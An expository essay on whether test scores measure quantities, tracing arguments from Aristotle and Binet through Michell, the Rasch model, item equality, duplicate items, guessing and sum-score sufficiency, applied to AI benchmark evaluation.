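According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that quantities such as length can be equal or unequal but have no degrees, since "one thing is not more four-foot than another", while qualities such as hotness and paleness do have degrees. Medieval followers of Aristotle used this distinction to argue against attempts to quantify heat. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, quotes a historian's summary of their argument that two hot bodies in contact don't make a greater heat in the way that two lengths make a greater length. They concluded that each intensity of heat was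 a separate quality, so a body that warmed up lost one quality and acquired another.

Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, illustrates the choice with shades of white. Each shade might differ from the next by a different kind of impurity, so that the steps towards pure white share only their direction, or the shades might differ only in how much of one thing they contain. The philosopher John Duns Scotus argued for the second view, explaining a change in the degree of a quality as the gain or loss of parts of the same kind. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme represented intensities, including velocity, with geometrical figures, using longer lines for greater intensities. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes this development as broadening the concept of quantity to include quantities that are not extensive.

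Scotus's solution applies addition to degrees instead of objects. Larroulet Philippi argues that the medieval objection, and many later ones, confuse addition among degrees with a separate condition, that an object gets its degree from the degrees of its parts.

Michell's condition is that the differences between magnitudes of a quantity vary only in size. Temperature meets this condition even though rising temperature turns ice into water and water into steam. These changes of state are differences in the substance, not in temperature itself, because different substances melt and boil at different temperatures.

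An ability is an intensive quantity only if we can compare the sizes of the gaps between systems as well as rank them. For example, we must be able to tell whether the gap in ability between systems that score 40 and 60 is larger than, smaller than or equal to the gap between systems that score 60 and 80.

### The case for a mere order

In 1860 the German physicist Gustav Fechner published methods for measuring the intensity of sensations. The French mathematician Jules Tannery objected that sensations aren't uniform enough to measure. A metre is the same length whether you add it to ten metres or to a hundred. But if you hold an object while it heats up, the feeling of warmth eventually turns into pain, so the later steps involve pain, which was absent from the earlier ones.

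The philosopher Henri Bergson agreed with Tannery that sensations are not quantities, but rejected his view that we can still rank sensations such as heat. Bergson thought that one degree can be greater than another only if it contains the other, as a large space contains a smaller one, so anything with a real order is already a quantity. In his view, sensations have no such order, and each is a different quality.

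An example Michell takes from Kant shows that Bergson was wrong to think order always implies quantity. The concepts human, primate, mammal, vertebrate and animal form an order from the most specific to the most general. Being human includes being a primate, which includes being a mammal. But the difference between humans and other primates is of a different kind from the difference between primates and other mammals. Neither difference includes the other, so it makes no sense to ask which is larger. Michell calls an attribute a heterogeneous order when its degrees are ordered but the differences between them are of different kinds.

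People often call a scale ordinal simply because they don't know how large the differences are. Larroulet Philippi quotes another philosopher's example of the crowds at two presidential inaugurations, where we might know which was larger without knowing by how much. Crowd size is still a number, so one crowd exceeds the other by a definite amount even if we don't know it. In a heterogeneous order there is no such amount, so a better instrument couldn't find it.

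The French psychologist Alfred Binet seems to have thought that intelligence was like this. His *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) presented an intelligence scale of 30 tests in increasing order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In the fourth, the child has to tell a piece of chocolate from a cube of white wood. In the twenty-ninth, the child draws what a folded and cut sheet of paper will look like when unfolded, and the last test asks for the difference between weariness and sadness. Binet deliberately varied the tests to cover a wide field quickly.

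Binet wrote that his scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence", because we can't lay intellectual qualities over each other as we can surfaces. He said it gives "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", but added that for practical needs the classification is "equivalent to a measure". Lewis Terman, who adapted the scale for American use, underlined the remark about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell suggests that Binet was drawing on Tannery and Bergson, but admits there is no direct evidence for this.

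Binet's practical point is sound for some uses. A school that wants to know which children need the most help only has to rank them. But he also intended the scale to show how many years a child was ahead or behind, and that can mislead. A year is a fixed amount of time, but intelligence need not grow by the same amount from age three to four as from ten to eleven.

### Whether harder items need a different kind of ability

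Michell turned Binet's remark into a general argument about mental tests. He considers three items x, y and z that test the same ability and increase in difficulty. To pass each one, a person needs resources such as facts, skills and strategies. Michell argues that the extra resources needed to pass y, beyond those needed for x, cannot be the same as the extra resources needed to pass z, presumably because anyone who could pass y would then pass z too. The two differences in ability are therefore of different kinds, and neither is larger than the other. Since a quantity needs differences that can be compared in size, the ability tested is a heterogeneous order.

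In the clearest case of an ability that is only ordered, each harder item requires everything the easier items require and something more, so anyone who passes an item also passes all the easier ones, barring careless mistakes. Michell adds that such an ability could produce answers that fit an item response model even though the ability isn't a quantity.

If Michell is right, a number poorly describes what a test taker can do, and a list of the facts they know and the operations they can perform would be better. Teaching would also work differently at different levels, because an intervention that moves someone from x to y might do nothing for someone stuck at y.

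The argument is convincing for some sets of items, such as 7 + 5, 27 + 35 and 3/4 + 2/5. A child must learn to carry to get from the first to the second, and to find a common denominator to get from the second to the third. To judge which step is larger, a teacher could compare how many hours each takes to teach or how many pupils fail at it, but those are amounts of time and numbers of pupils, not amounts of ability.

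Other items are harder simply because they demand more of the same thing. Repeating five digits from memory is harder than repeating four, and repeating six is harder still, but each step only adds one digit. People may start to group the digits once the list gets long, which would be a new strategy, but a psychologist would have to discover that by experiment. It doesn't follow from the fact that one list is harder than another, so Michell's claim that the required resources cannot differ in the same way is too strong as a general rule.

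Differences in kind between test items also need not be differences in kind within the ability. Melting ice and boiling water are different kinds of event, and Michell rightly denies that this makes temperature heterogeneous. A believer in arithmetic ability could similarly say that carrying and finding common denominators are different things that become possible as one underlying ability increases. Michell can reply that physicists have an account of temperature that doesn't consist of a list of things that melt and boil, while for arithmetic ability we may have only a list of tasks.

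Larroulet Philippi traces the disagreement to this point. Michell has also applied the argument to a scale of how independently elderly people can live, which covers activities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. In Michell's view, independence consists only of these capacities, and they differ in kind, so losing the ability to climb stairs can't be a larger or smaller loss of independence than losing the ability to bathe. Larroulet Philippi objects that on this account independence isn't even ordered, except in a special case. If one person can climb stairs but not bathe unaided, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither has all the other's capacities, so the account gives no basis for calling either one more independent or for calling them equal.

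The same objection applies to many tests. One pupil may be able to carry but not add fractions, while another can add simple fractions but not carry. They may have the same raw score, but on Michell's account their arithmetic abilities are neither equal nor ordered. The argument was supposed to leave test scores with an order, but it implies that they lack even that unless people acquire the relevant skills in a fixed sequence.

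Many psychometricians would reject Michell's starting point. They treat an ability as a theoretical attribute that causes the answers, and regard the skills needed for particular items as its effects. Larroulet Philippi also points out that the same attribute often has different underlying causes. One object is fragile because its atomic structure is irregular, another because its molecules are weakly bonded. One animal is fitter because it has longer legs, another because it sees better. This variety doesn't show that fragility or fitness is impossible to measure.

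This is a good answer to the claim that ability cannot be a quantity, but Larroulet Philippi notes that it may not help scientists who work with classical test theory, which largely avoids theories about attributes. That includes most people who report benchmark scores for AI systems, if Jo and Wilson are right about how nearly all current evaluations work. Someone who wants to say that the varied skills in a programming benchmark all come from one quantity has to propose a theory of that quantity and then test it.

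### The analogy with temperature

Optimists about psychological measurement often point to the history of the thermometer. Early instruments, called thermoscopes, could show that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. To put an evenly spaced scale on one, a maker had to know that its fluid expanded equally for equal rises in temperature, and there was no thermometer to check this with. The physicist Ernst Mach noted that different fluids don't expand in proportion to one another, so two thermometers that agree at both ends of a scale can disagree in the middle. He concluded that equal differences in temperature had no definite meaning until people agreed on a standard fluid.

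Hasok Chang and David Sherry have both written histories of how scientists escaped this circle, and Larroulet Philippi summarises what psychologists have taken from them. It took centuries of work, rather than a single test, to show that temperature is a quantity. Investigators adopted the idea provisionally and worked out how temperature was related to other quantities. They kept changes in air pressure and differences between flasks from affecting their readings, and the predictions they made from those readings were roughly right. As their theory improved, they used it to correct the instruments, which they then used to test the theory further. Some psychometricians conclude that no attribute was "born quantitative" and that reading comprehension may be at an earlier stage than temperature.

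This history is a good reply to anyone who demands one decisive test before psychologists may even assume that an ability is a quantity, but it is a weak basis for predicting whether abilities are quantities. Michell objects that the success of temperature doesn't show that every attribute with degrees is a quantity. People choose temperature as the example because the attempt to measure it succeeded, and the method would have looked much the same to the people using it if there had been no quantity to find. Sherry didn't promise that psychologists would succeed. He left them to compare their accomplishments with those of Joseph Black, the eighteenth-century chemist who separated heat from temperature, and to draw encouragement or discouragement from the comparison. Other critics think that psychology's subject matter is too different from that of physics for the analogy to be strong.

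Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquakes are a better comparison than temperature. They are complicated and mostly hidden, and experiments are of little use for discovering the quantities involved. Before the 1930s, seismologists mostly graded an earthquake by a mixture of effects, such as general panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground. Those scales are open to Michell's objection, because the step from panic to falling plaster differs in kind from the step from falling plaster to cracked ground.

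In 1935 Charles Richter assumed that the largest movement recorded by a particular type of seismometer, once corrected for distance and other influences, reflected an underlying quantity. To keep most of those influences roughly constant, he used only earthquakes and stations in Southern California. His assumption would fail if different stations gave the same earthquake different magnitudes after correction for distance, or if the ratio between the movements recorded for two earthquakes changed with distance. Later attempts to extend the scale beyond California exposed problems, and solving them led to better measures of earthquake size.

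So a varied list of effects can have a quantity behind it. Someone who sides with Michell could answer that Richter found a different attribute and the older scales remained rankings. That seems to me an accurate account of what happened, but it concedes most of what the optimists want. If so, researchers might one day measure a quantity that explains success on arithmetic tests, even though the number of correct answers still isn't a measurement of it.

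The Lexile programme, which assesses reading ability, comes closer to Richter's method than most work in psychology. Its researchers specified what makes a reading question difficult in terms of average sentence length and word rarity. In principle this allows two checks much like Richter's. A student should receive the same ability estimate from easy questions as from hard ones, and the ratio between two students' odds of success should stay the same at every level of difficulty. Larroulet Philippi says only that the programme's claims are definite enough to test, not that it has measured reading ability.

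A similar programme for AI systems would need to explain what makes one programming question harder than another, and by how much, without relying on how many systems fail each one. Researchers would then have to revise that explanation when its predictions failed. Larroulet Philippi reports that this kind of work is rare even in the human sciences, where critics complain that researchers apply ready-made statistical models whatever the subject and seldom let the results change their theories. Where that is true, the success of thermometry gives researchers no reason for optimism, because they are not doing what made it succeed.

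## Checking whether the items can be counted as equal

A raw score gives one point for each correct answer, so reading it as a number of equal steps assumes that the items are equal. In 1904 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike objected to this assumption in the case of a 50-word spelling test that Joseph Rice had given to 18,000 children. *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria* (Linacre, 2000) reprints the passage. Thorndike asked whether spelling "certainly" correctly is equal to spelling "because" correctly. In a group of about 120 children, he found that 30 missed "certainly" and only one missed "because". He concluded that all of Rice's results that relied on the words being equal were inaccurate.

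Thorndike's rule was to treat things as equal only if they can be "interchanged without making any difference to the issue involved". Which items pass depends on the issue. The words on a 50-word spelling test are interchangeable if a teacher only wants to know how many of them a child can spell. But swapping "because" for "certainly" could make a large difference if the teacher wants to know how much spelling ability the child has. According to *Thorndike's Scaling vs. Wood's Scoring*, Thorndike still thought the scales used in mental tests could be "of great service", despite being far inferior to physical ones.

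### What it can mean for items to be equal

Items can be equal in at least eight senses, and a test's items may be equal in some of them but not others. In the table, Pᵢ is a test taker's chance of answering item i correctly, and xᵢ is the item score, 1 or 0.

| Sense | Condition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | score = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | counting correct answers |
| Exchangeable draws | the tester draws every item at random from one defined domain | estimating how much of the domain a test taker would get right |
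| Same attribute | every Pᵢ depends on one ability and rises with it | using all the answers as evidence of that ability |
| Equal difficulty | Pᵢ reaches one half at the same ability for every item | comparing test takers near that ability who answered different items |
| Equal discrimination | Pᵢ rises equally steeply for every item | giving each correct answer the same weight in an estimate of ability |
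| Strict parallelism | Pᵢ = Pⱼ for every test taker | replacing one item with another without changing anyone's expected score |
| Independence given ability | at any one ability, the chance of getting both items right is Pᵢ × Pⱼ | treating each answer as a separate piece of evidence |
| Same behaviour for all groups | Pᵢ is the same for test takers of equal ability in every group | comparing test takers from different groups |

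Equal credit is a convention, and readers can check for it in the marking scheme. Wright and Linacre, in *The Differences Between Scores and Measures*, imagine an examination board that mixes medical and law questions and passes or fails candidates on the total. This makes medicine and law interchangeable for passing, although they remain different subjects.

Exchangeable draws require choosing items at random from a domain, such as the 5,000 most common English words. The words can differ in difficulty as much as Thorndike's did. If a child can spell 60% of them, each randomly drawn word has a 0.6 chance of being one the child can spell. Van der Linden (1979), in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, shows that the number correct then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, however difficult the words are. The psychometrician Lee Cronbach, quoted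 in *Educational Measurement* (2026), thought that his field began to write generally about sampling items, as well as people, only after Lord's 1955 work on random parallel tests.

When the answers themselves involve chance, van der Linden is stricter and argues that the binomial distribution requires the same chance of success on every item. This is true for repeated runs of one fixed test. The system from the earlier example, with a 0.9 chance on 50 questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 50, has the same true score as one with a 0.6 chance on all 100. But its scores vary less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 3.9 instead of 4.9. The items don't need equal chances if the tester draws new ones at random for every run, because each draw then has the average chance of 0.6.

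Checking for exchangeable draws requires finding out how the items got onto the test. A second random draw should also give a similar average. If everyone answers the same items, an unusually hard draw lowers all the scores together, so it affects estimates for the domain more than comparisons between test takers. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls the uncertainty in domain estimates absolute error and the uncertainty in comparisons relative error. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, holds test developers responsible for justifying the assumption that a domain exists.

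The usual check for a common attribute uses correlations. If success on two items rises with the same ability, test takers who pass one should tend to pass the other. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that under the Rasch model no two items correlate negatively and every item correlates positively with the total. An item that strong systems fail and weak ones pass is therefore worth checking, since its answer key may be wrong. But positive correlations are only weak evidence of a single attribute. Truong and colleagues also show that items drawing on several skills will correlate positively if the skills tend to go together and none of them reduces the chance of success.

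Thorndike checked difficulty by comparing how many of the same children missed each word. The result may not hold for other children, because the order of difficulty can change from group to group when items differ in discrimination. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but the first has a discrimination of 0.5 and the second of 2. A test taker of ability 1 has a 0.62 chance of getting the first right and a 0.88 chance of getting the second right. For a test taker of ability −1, the chances are 0.38 and 0.12. The second item will therefore be easier than the first for a strong class but harder for a weak one.

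To check discrimination, a tester can group the test takers by their score on the rest of the test and see how steeply success on each item rises from group to group. Within each group, parallel items must all have the same success rate. Van der Linden shows that one common model of scores for a whole population requires parallel items if everyone takes the same test, and says this condition "in practice will never be met". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined eight AI safety benchmarks and found that none met even the weaker condition of equal discrimination.

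### Whether adding assumes parallel items

McNeish and Wolf (2020) argue in *Thinking twice about sum scores* that adding item scores assumes the items are parallel, which matters if hardly any items are. They fitted a factor model to the scores of 301 people on six cognitive tasks. In this model, a latent variable explains the item scores, and each item's loading shows how closely it is tied to that variable. When they forced the items to be parallel, with equal loadings and equal error, the model's scores correlated perfectly with the plain totals. When they let the loadings differ, the standardized loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, and the totals accounted for only 76% of the variation in the model's scores. Two people with the same total could get different model scores because they had done well on different tasks.

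Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, reply that parallel items are sufficient but not necessary for using a total. This seems logically right. McNeish and Wolf show that the parallel model leads to the total, but it doesn't follow that anyone who uses a total must accept the model.

The six tasks are also a poor test of whether unequal weights matter when items share one attribute. Three are verbal, such as defining words, and three involve quick work with numbers, dots or letters. A single latent variable may describe all six badly, and then neither set of weights would give a good measure. McNeish and Wolf are still right that interpreting the total as an amount of one attribute requires evidence.

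### Items that favour one group

Items can depend on the same ability and still favour one group of test takers. Suppose two children are equally good at spelling, but only one grew up near a harbour. That child will probably find "schooner" easier to spell.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, give a version of this condition for families of AI models such as Llama and Qwen:

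log-odds of success = capability term + easiness of the item + adjustment for the item and family

The capability term allows for several skills, and the adjustment should be zero for every family. If it is 0.5 for one family and −0.5 for another, and the rest of the formula comes to zero, equally capable models have chances of success of 0.62 and 0.38. Zheng and Yang measure how differently the families respond to each item by the gap between its largest and smallest adjustments. Rescoring models on the items with small gaps changed the overall rankings little, but on four of five benchmarks it reversed the order of many pairs of models that had been within one percentage point of each other.

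A large gap doesn't prove that an item is unfair, because the item may involve a relevant skill that the capability term doesn't capture. The check can also miss unfairness that all the items share, because it estimates capability from the same answers. If every item favoured Llama models by the same amount, the formula would treat the advantage as capability, and all the adjustments could still be zero.

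### Three tests of the same four systems

Linacre thinks that Thorndike, at least in 1904, believed that measuring ability required equally difficult items. But Linacre derives the Rasch model, which allows items to differ in difficulty, from Thorndike's own demand that the result not depend on who chose the words. Suppose Ann spells 90 of 100 easy words and Ben spells 75. Ann's odds of success are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 3 to 1, so hers are three times his. If the comparison doesn't depend on the words, her odds should also be three times his on a harder list. If she spells 50 of 100 words on that list, he should spell 25. The ratio of their odds stays the same, even though the gap in their raw scores grows from 15 words to 25.

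In this example, four AI systems, perhaps successive versions of the same product, each take three ten-item tests. The example assumes that the Rasch model holds and that the systems' abilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the expected scores, meaning the averages over many runs.

| Test | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten items of difficulty 0 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
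| Ten items of difficulty 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Five items of each difficulty | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

On the easy test, progress seems to slow, with gains of 2.3 points for the first new version, 1.5 for the next and 0.7 for the last. On the hard test, progress seems to speed up, with the same gains in reverse order. On the mixed test, each version gains about 1.5 points, so progress looks steady. The developer could publish any of these charts without a marking error.

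All three tests rank the systems in the same order. Half the items in the mixed test are much harder than the rest, so items don't have to be equally difficult to rank the systems. The more able system is more likely to answer each item correctly, so its expected score is higher. Luck can still reverse the order in a single run.

The easy test shows that making items equal to one another isn't enough for equal intervals. Its items are equal in difficulty and discrimination, and they are strictly parallel. Even if they also met the other conditions in the table of senses, one step in ability would add 2.3 points at the bottom of this range and 0.7 at the top, because the chance of success on each item levels off as it nears 1.

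The steps on the mixed test are so even because mixing difficulties spreads the bends over a wider range. Sijtsma and colleagues note more generally that the curve linking ability to expected score is roughly straight in the middle and bends in the tails, and that the choice of items determines how far it departs from a straight line. Two successors to the four systems, with abilities of 4 and 5, would have expected scores of 8.6 and 9.4 on the mixed test. The gains would fall to 1.3 and then 0.8, and progress would seem to slow. Calling the progress "steady" also assumes that the steps from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 are equal amounts of ability, which none of these scores can establish.

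### Near-duplicate items

Suppose a programming test has ten questions, each on a different skill. System A solves six and system B solves five. Only B solves the question about reading dates. The tester then adds four more date questions that differ from the first only in wording, and B solves all four while A solves none. B now leads by 9 to 6, although neither system has changed, because the test counts reading dates five times and every other skill once.

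Repetition is sometimes justified. If the programmers at a company spend half their time on code that handles dates, a test of their work should probably include a lot of date questions. Repetition is a problem when nobody chose the weighting, for example because someone added questions by rewording old ones.

Even if an item and its copy are perfectly parallel, they aren't independent given ability. Among test takers who all have a 0.5 chance of getting the date question right, a quarter should get two independent questions of that kind right. If the second question is a copy of the first, half of them will get both right.

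The standard check, which goes back to the psychometrician Wendy Yen, compares answers with the predictions of an item response model. For each answer, the tester subtracts the predicted chance of success from the item score. The tester then correlates these remainders across test takers for each pair of items. A clearly positive correlation means that the two items share something besides the ability in the model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses 0.20 as one warning level and suggests that the few pairs above it on two AI benchmarks shared templates or topics. Researchers can also look for overlap in wording. In *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026), a language model rates how similar the items' incidental content is, and the researchers compare its ratings with the correlations.

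*Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, from the manual for the Rasch-modelling program Winsteps, advises that a test may need only one of two items whose remainders correlate above 0.7, because they share about half of their unexplained variation. It adds that such items can also have the highest correlations with the total, and so look like the best items on the test. The five date questions would look good for the same reason, because together they make up more than a third of the total that the tester compares each of them with.

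Equally difficult items aren't necessarily duplicates. *Redundant Items, Overfit and Measure Bias* describes a useful item as "as similar as possible, but as different as possible", one that deals with the same thing as the others but adds one item's worth of new information. For real duplicates, Winsteps' *Local Dependence* suggests combining the group into one item with partial credit. The five date questions would become a single item scored from 0 to 5. The model then no longer treats them as five independent pieces of evidence, but they still contribute up to five points to the raw total. A tester who wants dates to count once has to divide those points by five or drop four of the questions.

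Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for the size of this effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. If 100 items come in 20 groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the test is as informative as about 33 independent items. For a system that gets 60 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar items widens from about 50–70% to about 43–77%. If ρ is 1, the test is only as informative as 20 independent items, one for each group.

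Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this adjustment from the scores. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that they tend to be too small when a benchmark draws on only a few sources, and that adding more problems from those sources doesn't fix this. Clustered standard errors also don't correct the weighting, so system B would still lead by 9 to 6.

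### Guessing, floors and ceilings

On a question with four options, a test taker who knows nothing still has a 0.25 chance of being right. If someone answers correctly whenever they know the answer and otherwise guesses at random, then

expected score = number known + (number not known) / 4

On ten questions, an expected score of 4 corresponds to knowing two answers, and an expected score of 8 to knowing about 7.3. The second score is twice the first, but the second test taker knows more than three times as many answers.

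That calculation treats knowledge as all or nothing. Van der Linden rejects this and lets the chance of a correct answer take any value. Guessing still distorts the score in a Rasch model that allows for it. With four options and random guessing, the expected scores on the hard test in the example rise from 0.5, 1.2, 2.7 and 5.0 to about 2.9, 3.4, 4.5 and 6.3, and every gap shrinks by a quarter. The gap between the two weakest systems falls to about half a point. Luck can easily hide a gap that small, since pure guessing gives five or more correct answers out of ten about 8% of the time.

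A raw score also depends on whether the test taker is willing to guess. A system that knows four answers and declines the other six questions scores 4, while one that knows the same four and guesses the rest averages 5.5. In *Common Sense for Measurement*, Wright (1999) lists missing answers "miscounted as 'failures'" among the troubles with raw scores. To compare what the systems know, a tester should record refusals separately from wrong answers or tell every system to answer every question.

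Floors and ceilings distort the score even when nobody guesses. On the easy test, a score of s out of 10 corresponds to an ability equal to the natural logarithm of s/(10 − s). Moving from 5 to 6 correct answers requires about 0.4 more units of ability, and moving from 8 to 9 requires about 0.8. No finite ability has an expected score of 10. This is what Wright means when he says that one more correct answer at the extremes implies an infinite increment. In practice, a tester can infer from a perfect score that the system is probably well above the level of the items, but not how far above.

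Gaps in difficulty have a similar effect in the middle of a test. Suppose five items have difficulty 0 and the other five have difficulty 6. Going from an expected score of 2 to 3 takes about 0.8 units of ability, since the system only has to improve on the easy items. Going from 4 to 5 takes about 1.7, because by then it gets most of the easy items right and hardly any of the hard ones. Wright calls this clumping.

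A score near the ceiling can give an imprecise estimate of ability even if it barely changes when the system retakes the test. On the easy test, the scores of the system with ability 3 have a standard deviation of about 0.7 from run to run, compared with 1.6 for the system with ability 0. But the expected score rises by only about 0.45 points per unit of ability at ability 3, compared with 2.5 at ability 0. Dividing each standard deviation by the corresponding slope gives an uncertainty in ability of about 1.5 units for the strong system and 0.6 for the weak one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) similarly notes that single items are most informative about models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty, especially when the item discriminates well. To find out how good the strongest system is, the tester needs harder questions, because repeating the easy ones would mostly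 produce more scores of 9 and 10.

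## Checking whether the total ranks test takers correctly

Unequal items distort the gaps between scores much more than they distort the ranking. The three tests put the four AI systems in the same order but with different gaps between their scores. A total can rank test takers correctly under much weaker assumptions than the Rasch model makes. However, those assumptions only guarantee the order of groups of test takers who share a total, so a particular pair may still be ranked wrongly.

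### When the total contains all the information

Suppose two pupils, Ann and Ben, take a test with one easy problem and one hard one. Ann solves only the easy problem and Ben solves only the hard one. If the Rasch model is true, their answers are equally good evidence of ability, though many teachers would guess that Ben is the better pupil.

To see why, write θ for ability and b for an item's difficulty, so that the odds of success on an item are exp(θ − b). The chance of a right answer is the odds divided by (1 + odds), and the chance of a wrong one is 1 divided by (1 + odds). If the answers are independent given ability, the chance of a whole set of answers is the product of these terms:

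P(answers) = exp(θ × total) × exp(−B) / D(θ)

Here B is the sum of the difficulties of the solved items, and D(θ) is the product of (1 + odds) over every item on the test, solved or not. Ann and Ben have the same total, so when we divide the chance of Ann's answers by the chance of Ben's, every term that contains θ cancels. If the difficulties are 0 and 2, the ratio is exp(2), or about 7.4, so about 88% of pupils who solve exactly one problem will have solved the easy one, whatever their ability. The teacher therefore learns nothing more about a pupil's ability from knowing which one they solved. Ben's failure on the easy problem counts against him exactly as much as his success on the hard one counts in his favour.

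Statisticians call a number with this property a sufficient statistic. In the Rasch model, the total is sufficient for ability. Sijtsma and colleagues note that the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer proved that the Rasch model is the only one in which this is true, given one latent variable, independent answers and smoothly rising success curves.

The cancellation fails when discriminations differ. Each solved item then contributes θ multiplied by its own discrimination, so the answers affect the estimate of ability through a weighted sum:

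weighted total = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, showed that a total in which each correct answer is weighted by the item's discrimination contains all the information about ability. An item's difficulty doesn't affect its weight. In an extreme example, he gave two items a discrimination of 100 and two others a discrimination of 1. A test taker who solves only one of the high-discrimination items gets a weighted total of 100, and one who solves only the two low-discrimination items gets 2. Their unweighted totals are 1 and 2, which rank them in the opposite order.

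Birnbaum also had evidence that real items differ in discrimination. In five tests taken by 3,805 people, the correlation between an item and the total varied across items at least five times as much as sampling error would explain. Items also differed in discrimination in the safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied. So for most tests, the total leaves out some information about ability.

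### What a higher total implies

A total can leave out information and still rank test takers in the right direction. Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, proved a result for items scored right or wrong that needs only three conditions:

- a single latent variable drives the answers
- the answers are independent given that variable
- the chance of success on each item never falls as the variable rises

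The success curves can have any shape and differ from item to item, as long as none slopes downwards. Under these conditions, for any two totals, the chance of getting the higher one divided by the chance of getting the lower one never falls as ability rises. This property is called monotone likelihood ratio.

A test with two items shows why. Let u and v be a test taker's odds of success on them. The chances of totals 0, 1 and 2 are in the proportions 1 : u + v : uv. The chance of a total of 1 divided by the chance of 0 is u + v, which rises if either of the odds does. The chance of 2 divided by the chance of 1 is uv/(u + v), which equals 1/(1/u + 1/v) and also rises. Higher ability can't lower u or v, so it can't make lower totals more likely relative to higher ones. Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, proves this for any number of items, provided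 no chance of success is exactly 0 or 1, and corrects an error in an earlier proof. He credits the first proof to Ghurye and Wallace in 1959 and describes Grayson's as a special case of theirs.

The consequence that matters to testers follows from Bayes' theorem. For any level of ability t,

P(ability > t | total) never falls as the total rises

People with a total of 61 are therefore at least as likely as people with a total of 60 to be above any given level of ability. Statisticians say the first group's ability is stochastically higher. Its average ability is also at least as high.

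Suppose that half of a large collection of AI systems are "strong", with ability 1, and the other half have ability −1. All take a test with three items of difficulty 0, one with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. The share of strong systems is about 5% among those with no correct answers, 28% among those with one, 72% among those with two and 95% among those with three. The total orders the four groups correctly, even though the items differ greatly in discrimination.

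If a tester picks one individual system at random from those that scored 2 and another from those that scored 1, the higher scorer is more able only about 51% of the time. The two are equally able about 41% of the time, and the lower scorer is more able the remaining 8% of the time.

The tester can sometimes rank systems better by looking at which items each one solved. A system that solved only the sharp item has a total of 1 and a 73% chance of being strong, while a system that solved only the two weak items has a total of 2 and a 27% chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because about three-quarters of the systems that scored 2 did solve the sharp item. Zwitser and Maris (2016), in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, regard such reversals as a problem of fairness, since a test taker could object that the full record of answers supports a different ranking. They propose a minimum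 condition for using totals to evaluate individuals, which they call ordinal sufficiency. It requires that no set of answers point to a higher ability than a set with a higher total.

The statement about groups also assumes that the test takers come from one population. If a tester already knows that one system comes from a much weaker collection than another, a slightly higher total may not be enough to conclude that it is probably the more able of the two. The theorem also implies, without this assumption, that a more able system is at least as likely as a less able one to reach any given total.

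Neither consequence gives information about the size of a gap. Replacing every ability θ with its cube would preserve all three conditions and the order of the groups, but it would change the distances between them.

The result also depends on marking each item right or wrong. Van der Ark and Bergsma (2010), in *A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait*, point out that most well-known models for items with partial credit don't imply that result. They prove for many of those models that if the tester splits everyone into two groups at any cut-off score, the higher-scoring group has stochastically higher ability. This weaker property would be enough for a pass mark but not for a full ranking.

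### Two skills and two rankings

The condition most likely to fail is that the answers depend on a single latent variable. Suppose System 1 solves 90% of algebra questions and 40% of geometry questions, while System 2 solves 60% and 80%. The table gives their expected scores on two tests of 100 questions.

| Test | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 algebra, 30 geometry | 63 + 12 = 75 | 42 + 24 = 66 |
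| 30 algebra, 70 geometry | 27 + 28 = 55 | 18 + 56 = 74 |

System 1 scores 9 points higher on the first test, and System 2 scores 19 points higher on the second. They would tie if about 57% of the questions were algebra. A longer test with the same proportions of questions wouldn't help, because the percentages would be the same.

Each ranking correctly predicts how the systems would rank on more questions in the same mix, but doesn't show which system is better at mathematics. That depends on how much weight algebra and geometry should each get, which we can't determine from the systems' answers. An engineering firm that works mostly with drawings has a reason to prefer the second mix.

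Fitting a model with a single ability and weighted items wouldn't solve this either. The weights would come from how answers vary together across systems, which doesn't depend on how much geometry the firm needs.

If System 1 had solved 85% of the geometry questions, it would have led on every possible mix. Ünlü's extension of the theorem covers this case. A test taker who is at least as good at every skill is at least as likely to reach any given total, but when each of two test takers is better at something, the theorem doesn't apply to them. (Inferring ability from the total is slightly riskier with several skills, even for test takers who can be ordered, although in Ünlü's simulations this inference failed only under extreme and unrealistic settings.)

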